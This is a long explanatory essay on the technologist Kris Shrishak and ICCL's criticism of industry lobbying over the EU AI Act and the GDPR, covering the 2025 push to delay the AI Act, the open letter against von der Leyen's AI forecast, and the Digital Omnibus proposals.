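# Kris Shrishak on Big Tech lobbying and the EU's simplification of digital law

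## Who Kris Shrishak is and which laws are at issue

Kris Shrishak is a technologist who worked for several years on the European Union's digital laws at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation in Dublin. He and ICCL have criticised industry's influence on those laws, especially that of Big Tech, the largest US technology companies (chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft). The debate mainly concerns two laws. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to amend both through a package of two proposals called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission says the aim is simplification, meaning a lower administrative burden from its laws, while opponents call it deregulation.

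### From cryptography to the AI Act

Shrishak came to legislation from engineering. According to his profile at ICCL, he researched internet security and applied cryptography at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. His research included privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for computing on data while they stay encrypted or for proving that a piece of information exists without revealing it. At ICCL he became a Senior Fellow in Enforce, its technology unit, where he led the work on the AI Act, the Product Liability Directive and the European Health Data Space. He also wrote *AI: Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision* as an outside expert for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The German federal regulator had asked for help evaluating bias in AI systems and making people's data rights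 work in practice.

Enforce goes to court as well as to legislators, and much of its litigation concerns real-time bidding, the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a person sees on a web page. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with ICCL*, from when the AI Act was still a draft, Shrishak and his colleague Johnny Ryan said that these auctions expose a European's data 376 times a day. They called Ireland "a crucible of data protection" because Big Tech firms have their European headquarters there and, under the GDPR, the regulator in a company's home country leads cross-border cases. They had "little faith in self-regulation" and wanted law "properly conceived and robustly enforced". They also faulted the Commission for failing to make member states apply existing law.

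Shrishak has since left ICCL. In October 2025, before a hearing of the Irish parliament's AI committee, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ still gave his title as Senior Fellow. By April 2026 Enforce was recruiting, according to EDRi's *ICCL is hiring for an Enforce Artificial Intelligence Expert*, which does not mention him. The Council of Europe's *Kris Shrishak*, a speaker's page for a conference on 17 September 2026, describes him as formerly of ICCL and as an international consultant to the Council, a human rights body separate from the EU. Older profiles still carry the ICCL title, including *Dr Kris Shrishak* from IHREC, Ireland's human rights commission.

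### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

The heaviest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit, or if it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must assess and reduce its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and a human can oversee it. The provider must then show that the system conforms to the law, and for most of the listed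 uses it assesses this itself. This is easier if the provider follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from European standards bodies, because it is then presumed to comply with the law. The deployer, for example an employer who buys the system, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning someone competent to supervise the system.

Transparency duties cover cases where people might not realise they are dealing with AI. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Article 50(2) also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The law firm Taylor Wessing discusses this rule in *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*.

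The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which developers build into many products, such as chatbots. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it for serious dangers, mitigate them, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

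The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) explains that the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities police high-risk systems. The design of those authorities therefore matters a good deal. Ireland planned to house its AI office inside the Department of Enterprise. RTÉ reported that ICCL would ask instead for an independent body with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical staff.

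Legislators gave companies time to prepare. The original timetable ran as follows:

| Date | Duties that begin to apply | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions | National authorities |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose model duties | Commission, with power to fine from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit; transparency duties | Mainly national authorities |
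| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | National authorities |

Industry later fought over the last two rows. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the political agreement of 7 May 2026, which amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties had taken effect.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. One of the two rules that matter most here is its scope, which covers personal data, meaning any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A name is an easy case, but a browsing history stored under a random number is harder, because one company may be able to link the number to a person while another cannot. In the *Breyer* case of 2016, decided under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice held that a changing internet address could be personal data for a website operator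 that had legal means of getting the user's identity from the internet provider. A narrower definition of personal data would exempt some data from every GDPR duty.

The other rule is that an organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data. Consent is one of six grounds. Another, legitimate interest, lets a company use data without consent if it has a lawful interest that requires the data and outweighs the rights and interests of the people concerned. Those people may object. Stricter conditions apply to data about health, ethnicity, political opinions and some other sensitive matters. The GDPR also requires a company to specify its purpose for using the data and limits how long it may keep the data.

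These rules affect AI directly because developers train large models on text and images from the web that are full of personal data. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that doubt over whether legitimate interest is a valid legal ground for training has hindered European AI development. It is hardly practical for a company to ask everyone who appears on the web for consent, but those people can hardly object to a use they have never heard of.

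### The lobbying of 2022 and 2023

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models. Shrishak argued for adding them when governments began to consider it. He and Risto Uuk wrote an article, published in Euractiv on 30 May 2022, under a headline warning that the law would not stand the test of time if it left such models out. Large developers wanted the duties to fall on whoever used a model in a risky way. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had made this case to EU officials in autumn 2022, in a paper that said its model GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk.

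European companies lobbied too. In June 2023 more than 150 executives of companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter warning that the European Parliament's version of the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. That November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the models, a position close to that of the developers Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. According to the headline of Shrishak's reply in Euronews, this "regression to self-regulation" would leave the Act unable to prevent harm. The December 2023 compromise kept binding duties but reserved the demanding ones for the most powerful models.

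So the industry won part of what it wanted, and it was never only American. The American and European camps are also hard to separate. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included a small investment, and some members of the European Parliament asked whose interests the French company had been representing.

### The Draghi report and the Competitiveness Compass

The most influential argument for lighter rules appeared in September 2024 in *The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024). Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, wrote the report at the request of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. His argument starts from growth. At constant prices, the EU's economy was slightly more than 15% smaller than that of the US in 2002 and 30% smaller in 2023. Faster US population growth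 explains part of the gap, but a large gap per person remains, and Draghi attributes about 70% of that to lower productivity in the EU. Real disposable income per head has grown almost twice as fast in the US since 2000. Without growth, he argues, Europe cannot pay for its social model, climate goals or defence.

He then says that much of the problem lies in digital technology. Outside the main information and communication industries, European productivity roughly kept pace with American productivity from 2000 to 2019. *The future of European competitiveness* reports that nobody in the EU has built a firm worth over €100 billion from scratch in the past fifty years, while all six US companies worth over €1 trillion were created in that period. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that were later worth more than $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most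 of them to the US.

Draghi names regulation as one of several causes, along with weak links between universities and business, scattered public research money, scarce computing power and a fragmented single market. He counts around 100 technology laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks, but his argument is more specifically about the fixed costs of compliance. A start-up cannot spread these costs over billions in revenue as a large company can, and it pays more when national authorities interpret EU law differently or add their own requirements. He argues that, as a result, "only larger companies – which are often non-EU based –" can afford to comply, which would mean that strict rules protect the firms many Europeans want them to restrain.

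Draghi applies this to both laws. He cites the AI Act's computing threshold as an example of a precautionary approach that dictates business practices in advance, and notes that some leading models already exceed it. He argues that limits on storing and processing data raise costs and hinder the creation of the large, integrated data sets that AI training needs, while US companies assemble such data privately and China can do so through the state. His best example is health research. The GDPR contains options for using patient data, but member states have adopted them unevenly, so drug developers cannot access records that the law would let them use. In a passage quoted in IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, he asks for simpler GDPR rules, harmonised application across countries and the removal of overlaps with the AI Act.

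This argument is serious and is strongest on small firms and fragmentation, but the evidence on the two laws is thinner. The AI Act entered into force a month before the report appeared and the GDPR began to apply in 2018, so neither can explain a gap that was already widening in the 2000s. Draghi does not estimate how much either law reduces productivity, and he says the EU lacks a common method for measuring regulatory burdens. His evidence of duplication across 13 EU laws comes from BusinessEurope, an employers' lobby. He also compares about 13,000 EU acts with some 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions in the US. He qualifies this comparison, but it leaves out the rules that US federal agencies write.

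In 2024, Mario Draghi proposed a vice-president for simplification, a stress test of all existing regulation, and an assessment of digital rules with the aim of exempting small firms from those that only large firms can follow. A year later, he called for a pause on the AI Act's high-risk rules in a speech that Euronews (2025) covered.

On 29 January 2025, the Commission turned Draghi's diagnosis into a five-year economic plan, the Competitiveness Compass. The plan adopted his three main areas for action (innovation, decarbonisation and security) and set targets to cut administrative burden by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. Von der Leyen had already announced the 25% target for reporting requirements in March 2023, before Draghi's report.

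### Simplification and deregulation

A percentage target measures what companies spend but not any loss to the public. For example, software that ranks job applicants analyses CVs, which Euronews (2025) lists among the AI Act's high-risk uses. The provider's technical documentation must describe the system's purpose and design, the origin of its training data, its accuracy for the groups it will be used on, and foreseeable risks of discrimination. A regulator can request this documentation, which matters because rejected applicants cannot inspect the software themselves.

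It would be simplification if the Commission published a standard form and let providers reuse the same description of their data for the GDPR's impact assessment, because providers would save hours and the regulator would still learn everything it did before. The Act already contains some simplification, since small firms may submit the documentation in a shorter form. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* describes the Commission's aim in these terms, as removing overlaps and harmonising reporting. Deleting the requirement to record accuracy for different groups would also save providers hours, which would count equally towards the 25%, but it would be deregulation because it would remove a protection. A provider whose software marks down older applicants would no longer have to produce the figures that would reveal it.

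Many real proposals are harder to classify. Exempting small firms, as Draghi suggests, may be sound policy for start-ups, but a biased system harms a job applicant just as much if its maker has only thirty employees. Delay is the most contested case. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The law firm CMS argues in *Digital omnibus on AI* that such measures leave the obligations and core safeguards intact and merely recognise that companies must be able to comply. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, disagrees, calling the amending law "a deregulation file presented as simplification" in *AI Omnibus deal*. Under the definitions above, a delay is hard to classify because it deletes nothing from the statute but leaves someone who applies for a job in early 2027 without the protection.

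## 2025: the calls to delay the AI Act and the letter on AI hype

The campaign to postpone the AI Act took shape in June 2025. The Act's prohibitions already applied by then, and its duties for general-purpose models were due to apply in two months. The campaign's slogan, "stop the clock", came from an earlier dispute over sustainability rules for companies, in which legislators postponed duties that were already law. Shrishak and ICCL spent that summer asking for faster enforcement. In November Shrishak raised the related complaint that the Commission's president was getting her view of AI from the heads of American technology companies.

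### The case for stopping the clock

Poland then chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, and put the idea of a delay to ministers on 6 June. The US Chamber of Commerce, an American business lobby, backed it the same day. Helzer and Torres (2025), two of its directors, argued that the Act was not ready. They said that the Commission's AI Office was not fully operational, national authorities were underdeveloped, and officials were still drafting guidance and the code of practice for general-purpose models. They also called the definition of high-risk systems vague, put a small developer's initial costs at €300,000 to €400,000 (a figure they attributed to the EU's impact assessment), and complained that the heaviest burdens fell on general-purpose models, most of which American companies make.

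Their evidence that Europe was falling behind is weak. They compared Eurostat's finding that 13.5% of EU enterprises used AI in 2024 with a figure of 98% for American small businesses. But the American figure includes any firm with at least one "AI-enabled tool", and none of the Act's duties applied in 2024.

European companies followed on 3 July, when nearly 50 chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The group included leaders from Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips. They wanted the pause to cover high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to begin within a month. Nils Rauer, an AI specialist at Pinsent Masons, stressed in the law firm's *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI*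 (2025) that the executives did not dispute the need for regulation and were concerned about legal certainty. That is fair, but they wanted the two years partly for "further simplification of the new rules", so the pause would also have been a chance to change the Act before most of it applied.

Their best argument was that the harmonised standards were late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. This matters because the Act's wording is general. A company that makes CV-ranking software must train it on "sufficiently representative" data and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would specify what to measure and how. Without one, the company has to guess, and a regulator may later disagree. It has to guess early because a product that must comply in August 2026 is already in development in 2025.

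The problem of late standards could be addressed without a two-year pause. Companies may comply without following a standard, and Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), dated 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts wrote that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards. They cited research on industry's influence over the standards process, but that influence does not prove that industry slowed the process down. Blaming industry also does little to help a small manufacturer that had no part in writing the standards and still needs to know how to test its product.

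Mario Draghi made a narrower request on 16 September, at a Commission conference held a year after his report on competitiveness. Kroet and Genovese (2025), in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, quote him as saying that the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. He wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". His assessment undercuts part of the executives' July request. The general-purpose duties they had wanted to postpone had begun on schedule six weeks earlier, and Draghi, the most prominent advocate of a pause, saw no great trouble with them, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone under them. His own proposal also has a difficulty, because it is hard to learn much about the drawbacks of the high-risk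 duties while they are paused.

Draghi's opinion was influential in Brussels. The European Commission's *The Draghi report* (2025), a page for the same conference, says that his recommendations directly inspired 90% of the flagship initiatives in the Commission's competitiveness plan. Even so, the Commission declined in July to consider a general grace period, and in late October it still said it was not considering stopping the clock. CEWSE's *Debate on the future of EU AI regulation* (2025), published in Warsaw on 24 September, reported instead that a delay of up to a year for the high-risk rules was under consideration. On 19 November the Commission proposed a longer delay.

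Talk of delay may have contributed to the lack of readiness that supporters of a delay complained about. In September, epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, and 30 other organisations wrote in a letter that almost no member state had designated its authorities, although the deadline had passed. They argued that governments were hesitating because they feared wasting effort on a law that Brussels might soon change. The letter offers little direct evidence of what ministers were thinking, but governments had a clear reason to wait. Businesses were also divided. The signatories cited "Let the Clock Run", a statement from the TIC Council, the trade association for testing and certification companies, which stand to earn money from the Act.

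### How much of this was Big Tech?

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compile the most widely quoted figures on technology lobbying from companies' declarations in the EU's transparency register. They found that the digital industry spent €97 million a year in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* adds the groups' estimate of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025) reports that the groups also calculated that Big Tech companies had more than one lobby meeting a day with Commission officials.

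The €151 million covers the whole digital industry, although headlines tended to attribute it to Big Tech. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent a little over €35 million in 2025, roughly a quarter of the total. Meta was the largest single spender at €10 million. The ten biggest spenders, which include Spain's Telefónica, South Korea's Samsung and the trade association Digital Europe, spent €49 million. Large technology companies nevertheless spent more than any other sector in a narrower ranking of 173 companies and associations from June 2026, with €73 million against €66.7 million for banking (Pisonero Hernández, 2026, *Tech giants top lobbying spending*). These figures don't measure what the spending achieved.

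The most prominent call for a pause came from European companies, which is a bigger problem for the charge against Big Tech. *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) names ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral among them. They had their own reasons for wanting a pause. Philips makes medical devices and Siemens makes industrial equipment, so they would face the high-risk duties directly, while Mistral develops general-purpose models. These companies have since moved closer to the Commission. The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports that Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens formed the group in June 2026, with direct access to von der Leyen. The same month, the Commission appointed Siemens' chair, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as an adviser on industrial AI. E&E News' *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers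 conflict-of-interest criticism* reports that this was weeks after Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the AI rules.

American companies did press for looser rules, and some, including Google, wanted a grace period for the general-purpose code. Their ally Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose laws targeted American technology companies. Big Tech was therefore part of the campaign and spent heavily while it was under way. But some of Europe's largest manufacturers wanted the delay at least as openly, so it is much harder to argue that the delay was Big Tech's project.

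### What Shrishak and ICCL asked for

ICCL made its own complaint about unclear rules four months before the Chamber did. The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what this definition includes. ICCL objected to them in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

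One objection concerned logistic regression, an old statistical method that weighs several factors to estimate a probability, such as the chance that a person qualifies for a benefit. The guidelines place it outside the Act when it is used to improve mathematical optimisation, but ICCL argued that another paragraph brings it back in whenever it shapes a model that makes decisions about people. ICCL also found that the guidelines contradict a recital in the Act. Under the recital, the capacity to infer takes a system beyond "basic data processing", but under the guidelines some methods can infer without going beyond it. ICCL also called the Commission's reasoning "bizarre" for treating long use of a method as a sign that it is not AI.

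ICCL's argument is the stronger one. When a faulty model denies someone a benefit, the harm is the same however old the method is. Even if a broad definition covered ordinary statistics, the heavy duties would apply only to sensitive uses and safety components, so a shop that forecasts its sales by regression would not face them.

On 3 July, the day the chief executives published their letter, Shrishak wrote to Ireland's enterprise minister, Peter Burke. His letter, *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions* (Shrishak, 2025), concerned the AI Act's bans, which had applied since February and would carry penalties from 2 August. ICCL had material from a legal action by fourteen US state attorneys general against TikTok. It believed the material showed that the app's recommender system, which chooses the videos a user sees, harmed children in ways that broke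 the Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. But it could not file a complaint, because Ireland had published a list of authorities without saying which would enforce the bans. Shrishak asked the government to name and fund the responsible authorities by 2 August.

Two weeks later ICCL published a survey of the nine Irish bodies that were to receive powers in August 2026 to protect fundamental rights under the Act. Seven replied, and none of them had received extra resources or any sign that they soon would, according to Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* (2025). The government had told some of them that it did not intend to provide any. Shrishak said ICCL understood that only the Data Protection Commission, Ireland's privacy regulator, had the technical expertise for the job.

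The Chamber and Shrishak both said that national authorities were not ready. The Chamber wanted the law to wait for them, while Shrishak wanted the government to hurry. Which of them was right depends on the duty. The bans do not rely on harmonised standards, and a regulator can investigate TikTok without one, so late standards did not justify leaving the bans without an enforcer. The high-risk duties are a harder case, because manufacturers would still not have known how to test their products even if Irish regulators had been given more money. Both sides also wanted clarity, but industry hoped to see its obligations reduced, while ICCL wanted the Commission to confirm that a disputed class of systems was covered.

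Neither ICCL nor Shrishak signed the civil society letter of 9 July, and ICCL was not among the 31 organisations that wrote in September. Abeba Birhane's AI Accountability Lab signed both letters. Birhane, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, later wrote with Shrishak. Organisations don't sign letters for many reasons, so ICCL's absence is not evidence that it disagreed. No public statement by Shrishak on the two-year pause is known from these months, so it would be wrong to credit him with the letters' arguments.

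### The letter to von der Leyen

That year Shrishak also criticised what the Commission believed about AI. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published in April 2025, forecast that the next generation of models would bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that matches human abilities across many kinds of task. In *The EU AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), Shrishak called the plan "closer to fiction than reality". He argued that the Commission was copying Big Tech's approach of training ever larger models in ever larger data centres, and ignoring methods that need less computing power and smaller amounts of better data.

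Von der Leyen had been saying similar things. At a summit in Paris in February, she attributed the forecast to others: "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By 20 May she was saying "we" instead of "some". She recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we" had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU allocates 90% of its money at the start of a seven-year cycle, and she cited AI and natural disasters as examples of what nobody can plan for so far ahead.

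ICCL filed a request for access to documents, asking the Commission for the evidence behind the sentence. The Commission supplied its sources after what the letter's signatories called a lengthy process. They were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. None of these three companies is among the five usually called Big Tech, though Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

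ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen on 10 November. It had 73 first signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and Shrishak was one of them. They called her claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and its sources "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", as quoted in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. They asked her to retract it, to examine such marketing claims carefully and to seek impartial scientific evidence. Shrishak warned that by promoting hype the Commission risked harmful policies and wasted public money. A Commission spokesperson's reply was more cautious than the speech. The spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on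 EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

Four days later ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle big tech* (2025) reports that the Commission's reply to the access request contained a link that pointed to ChatGPT. Shrishak argued that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in public documents, even when staff have checked the output. The Commission answered that it had guidelines for staff and that there was "always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The link suggests that someone used ChatGPT to find a source, but it does not show that ChatGPT wrote the reply.

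Shrishak followed up with an article in EUobserver, a Brussels news site, and another with Birhane on 17 November, by which time more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed the letter. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), the second article, tried to estimate the cost of the hype. The Commission's in-house chatbot, GPT@EC, would cost about €7 million over three years. It relies on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. Shrishak and Birhane also pointed to the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% of the electricity in the Dublin and Meath area in 2023.

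These costs are real, but they do not show that von der Leyen's sentence led to any spending, because the Commission spent most of the cloud money before she spoke and would need cloud services even without a chatbot. The April plan is better evidence for their argument. Its forecast about general intelligence appears in the section that justifies "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, for which the Commission hoped to mobilise €20 billion. A forecast of the kind Shrishak criticised was therefore part of the reason for the investment.

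### The sources and the forecast

The complaint about sources holds up. The Commission named three executives whose companies gain when governments expect rapid progress, and its public reply did not dispute the list. It is unclear whether officials consulted the executives' statements when they drafted the speech or looked for them after ICCL asked, but neither would amount to a scientific assessment. The Commission could have cited better evidence, such as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, had published in March 2025, two months before the speech. It found that the length of the software tasks that models could complete was doubling about every seven months.

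But the signatories also called the forecast itself inaccurate, and they were wrong about that. A forecast can be right even if the person repeating it has poor reasons for doing so. *President of European Commission expects human level AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, had interpreted the speech more generously, as a sign that von der Leyen now expected faster progress in general, and the results of 2026 support that interpretation.

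METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model with a 27-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. METR now estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months, and on METR's coding and optimisation tasks the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

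The results in mathematics are more striking. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science since 2002, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Altman and Amodei, whose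 statements the signatories had dismissed as marketing, run two of the companies responsible, OpenAI and Anthropic.

"Human reasoning" is a loose phrase, and METR's time horizons come largely from software tasks. But von der Leyen said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning in 2026, and in mathematics and programming it did more than approach it.

None of this answers Shrishak's point that people already suffer discrimination and privacy violations from AI, which TechCentral.ie quotes alongside his criticism of the speech. If anything, rapid progress makes rules more urgent for software that decides who gets a job or a loan. Opponents of delay could also cite rapid progress, though the letter's signatories were badly placed to do so. In May von der Leyen had expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, yet in November, nine days after the letter, the Commission proposed postponing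 most of the high-risk duties due to begin that year.

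## The Digital Omnibus, November 2025 to December 2026

The package of 19 November 2025 proposed much more than a pause. The AI Omnibus would postpone and trim the AI Act, and the Data Omnibus would amend the GDPR and EU rules on cookies, data sharing and security incident reporting. Hayes Solicitors' *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* quotes the Commission as seeking clarifications that "stimulate innovation" and "cut administrative compliance costs", particularly for businesses.

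The Commission projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the figure as a measure of the size of the problem. Spread over four years, though, it comes to about €1.25 billion a year, less than 0.01% of the EU's annual output. Savings that small cannot do much to close the productivity gap that Draghi described. Any larger benefit would have to come from products that companies would otherwise not have built, and that benefit is much harder to estimate.

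The Commission also did not make a full impact assessment, as the German news site netzpolitik.org points out in *Digitaler Omnibus*, its collected coverage of the package. A full assessment would have compared alternatives and examined how each might harm the people the rules protect. The Commission called its changes "targeted", a word that Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) repeats. The word fits the single portal for incident reports, one of the measures listed in Clifford Chance's *All aboard the Digital Omnibus?* (2025), but it poorly describes a new definition of personal data, on which every duty in the GDPR depends. Without a full assessment, legislators had an estimate of what companies would save but no comparable estimate of what anyone else might lose, though this doesn't prove that the changes are harmful.

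### The proposed changes to the AI Act

The Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of support such as harmonised standards, replacing the fixed dates of August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. Once it decided that enough support existed, companies would have six months to comply for listed uses and twelve for products. If it never made that decision, the duties would apply on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, so the longest delay would be 16 months. This addressed the complaint about late standards but made the start date uncertain. KI Bundesverband, which broadly welcomed the package, objected that companies could not plan around a date that depended on a Commission decision.

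The delay also has a permanent effect, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A later start therefore exempts more systems. Under the original timetable, a company that launched CV-ranking software in autumn 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements. Under the later one, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting them, so applicants ranked by the software lose a protection for much longer than 16 months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

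Since February 2025, the Act's AI literacy rule had required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission proposed that it and the member states should only encourage this. An employer could then leave staff untrained on most AI tools without breaking the Act. Employers would still have to assign a competent person to supervise a high-risk system, once that duty began to apply.

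A gap in the high-risk category lets a provider whose system serves a listed use avoid the category by judging that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The original Act required the provider to document that judgement and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed keeping the documentation requirement but dropping registration. A regulator could still have asked for the provider's reasoning, but only after finding out that the system existed. A journalist or a rejected applicant could not have looked the system up.

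The original Act already offered smaller firms simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. The Commission proposed to extend this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for companies with the relief it is the lower of the two. The maximum for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would therefore fall from €15 million to €3 million.

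### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission proposed that whether data are personal should depend on which organisation holds them. A browsing history stored under a random number would then fall outside the GDPR for any company that cannot reasonably find out whose it is, even if another company could. A company that cannot identify the person would not have to explain its use of the history, delete it on request or have a legal ground for keeping it.

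The Commission could cite the EU's Court of Justice, which held in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. But the proposal added that data do not become personal for their holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This addition is hard to reconcile with the 2023 *Scania* case, in which the Court held that a vehicle identification number can indirectly be personal data for a manufacturer that passes it to someone able to link it to an owner. The addition matters most for data brokers, whose business is passing data on.

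The second major change concerned AI training. Developers could already rely on legitimate interest, but only the general GDPR rule and a non-binding opinion from the European Data Protection Board supported them. A new Article 88c would state that developing and operating an AI system can be a legitimate interest. The company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, who would get an unconditional right to object. In practice, a developer would no longer have to defend relying on legitimate interest in principle, only how it had weighed the interests.

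The proposal also covered sensitive data, such as a person's health or political opinions, that end up in a training set despite efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove the data unless this took disproportionate effort, in which case it could leave them in and prevent the system from revealing them. Removing one person's details from a finished model is difficult, so large developers might use this exception often.

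### The comparison with industry's requests

There is no known comment by Shrishak on a specific provision of either proposal, or provision-by-provision analysis by ICCL, though either may exist. Allied groups supplied the detailed criticism. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, is the most ambitious attempt to trace the text to lobbying. It compares the Commission's wording with what companies and their associations had asked for in consultation responses, position papers and letters to governments.

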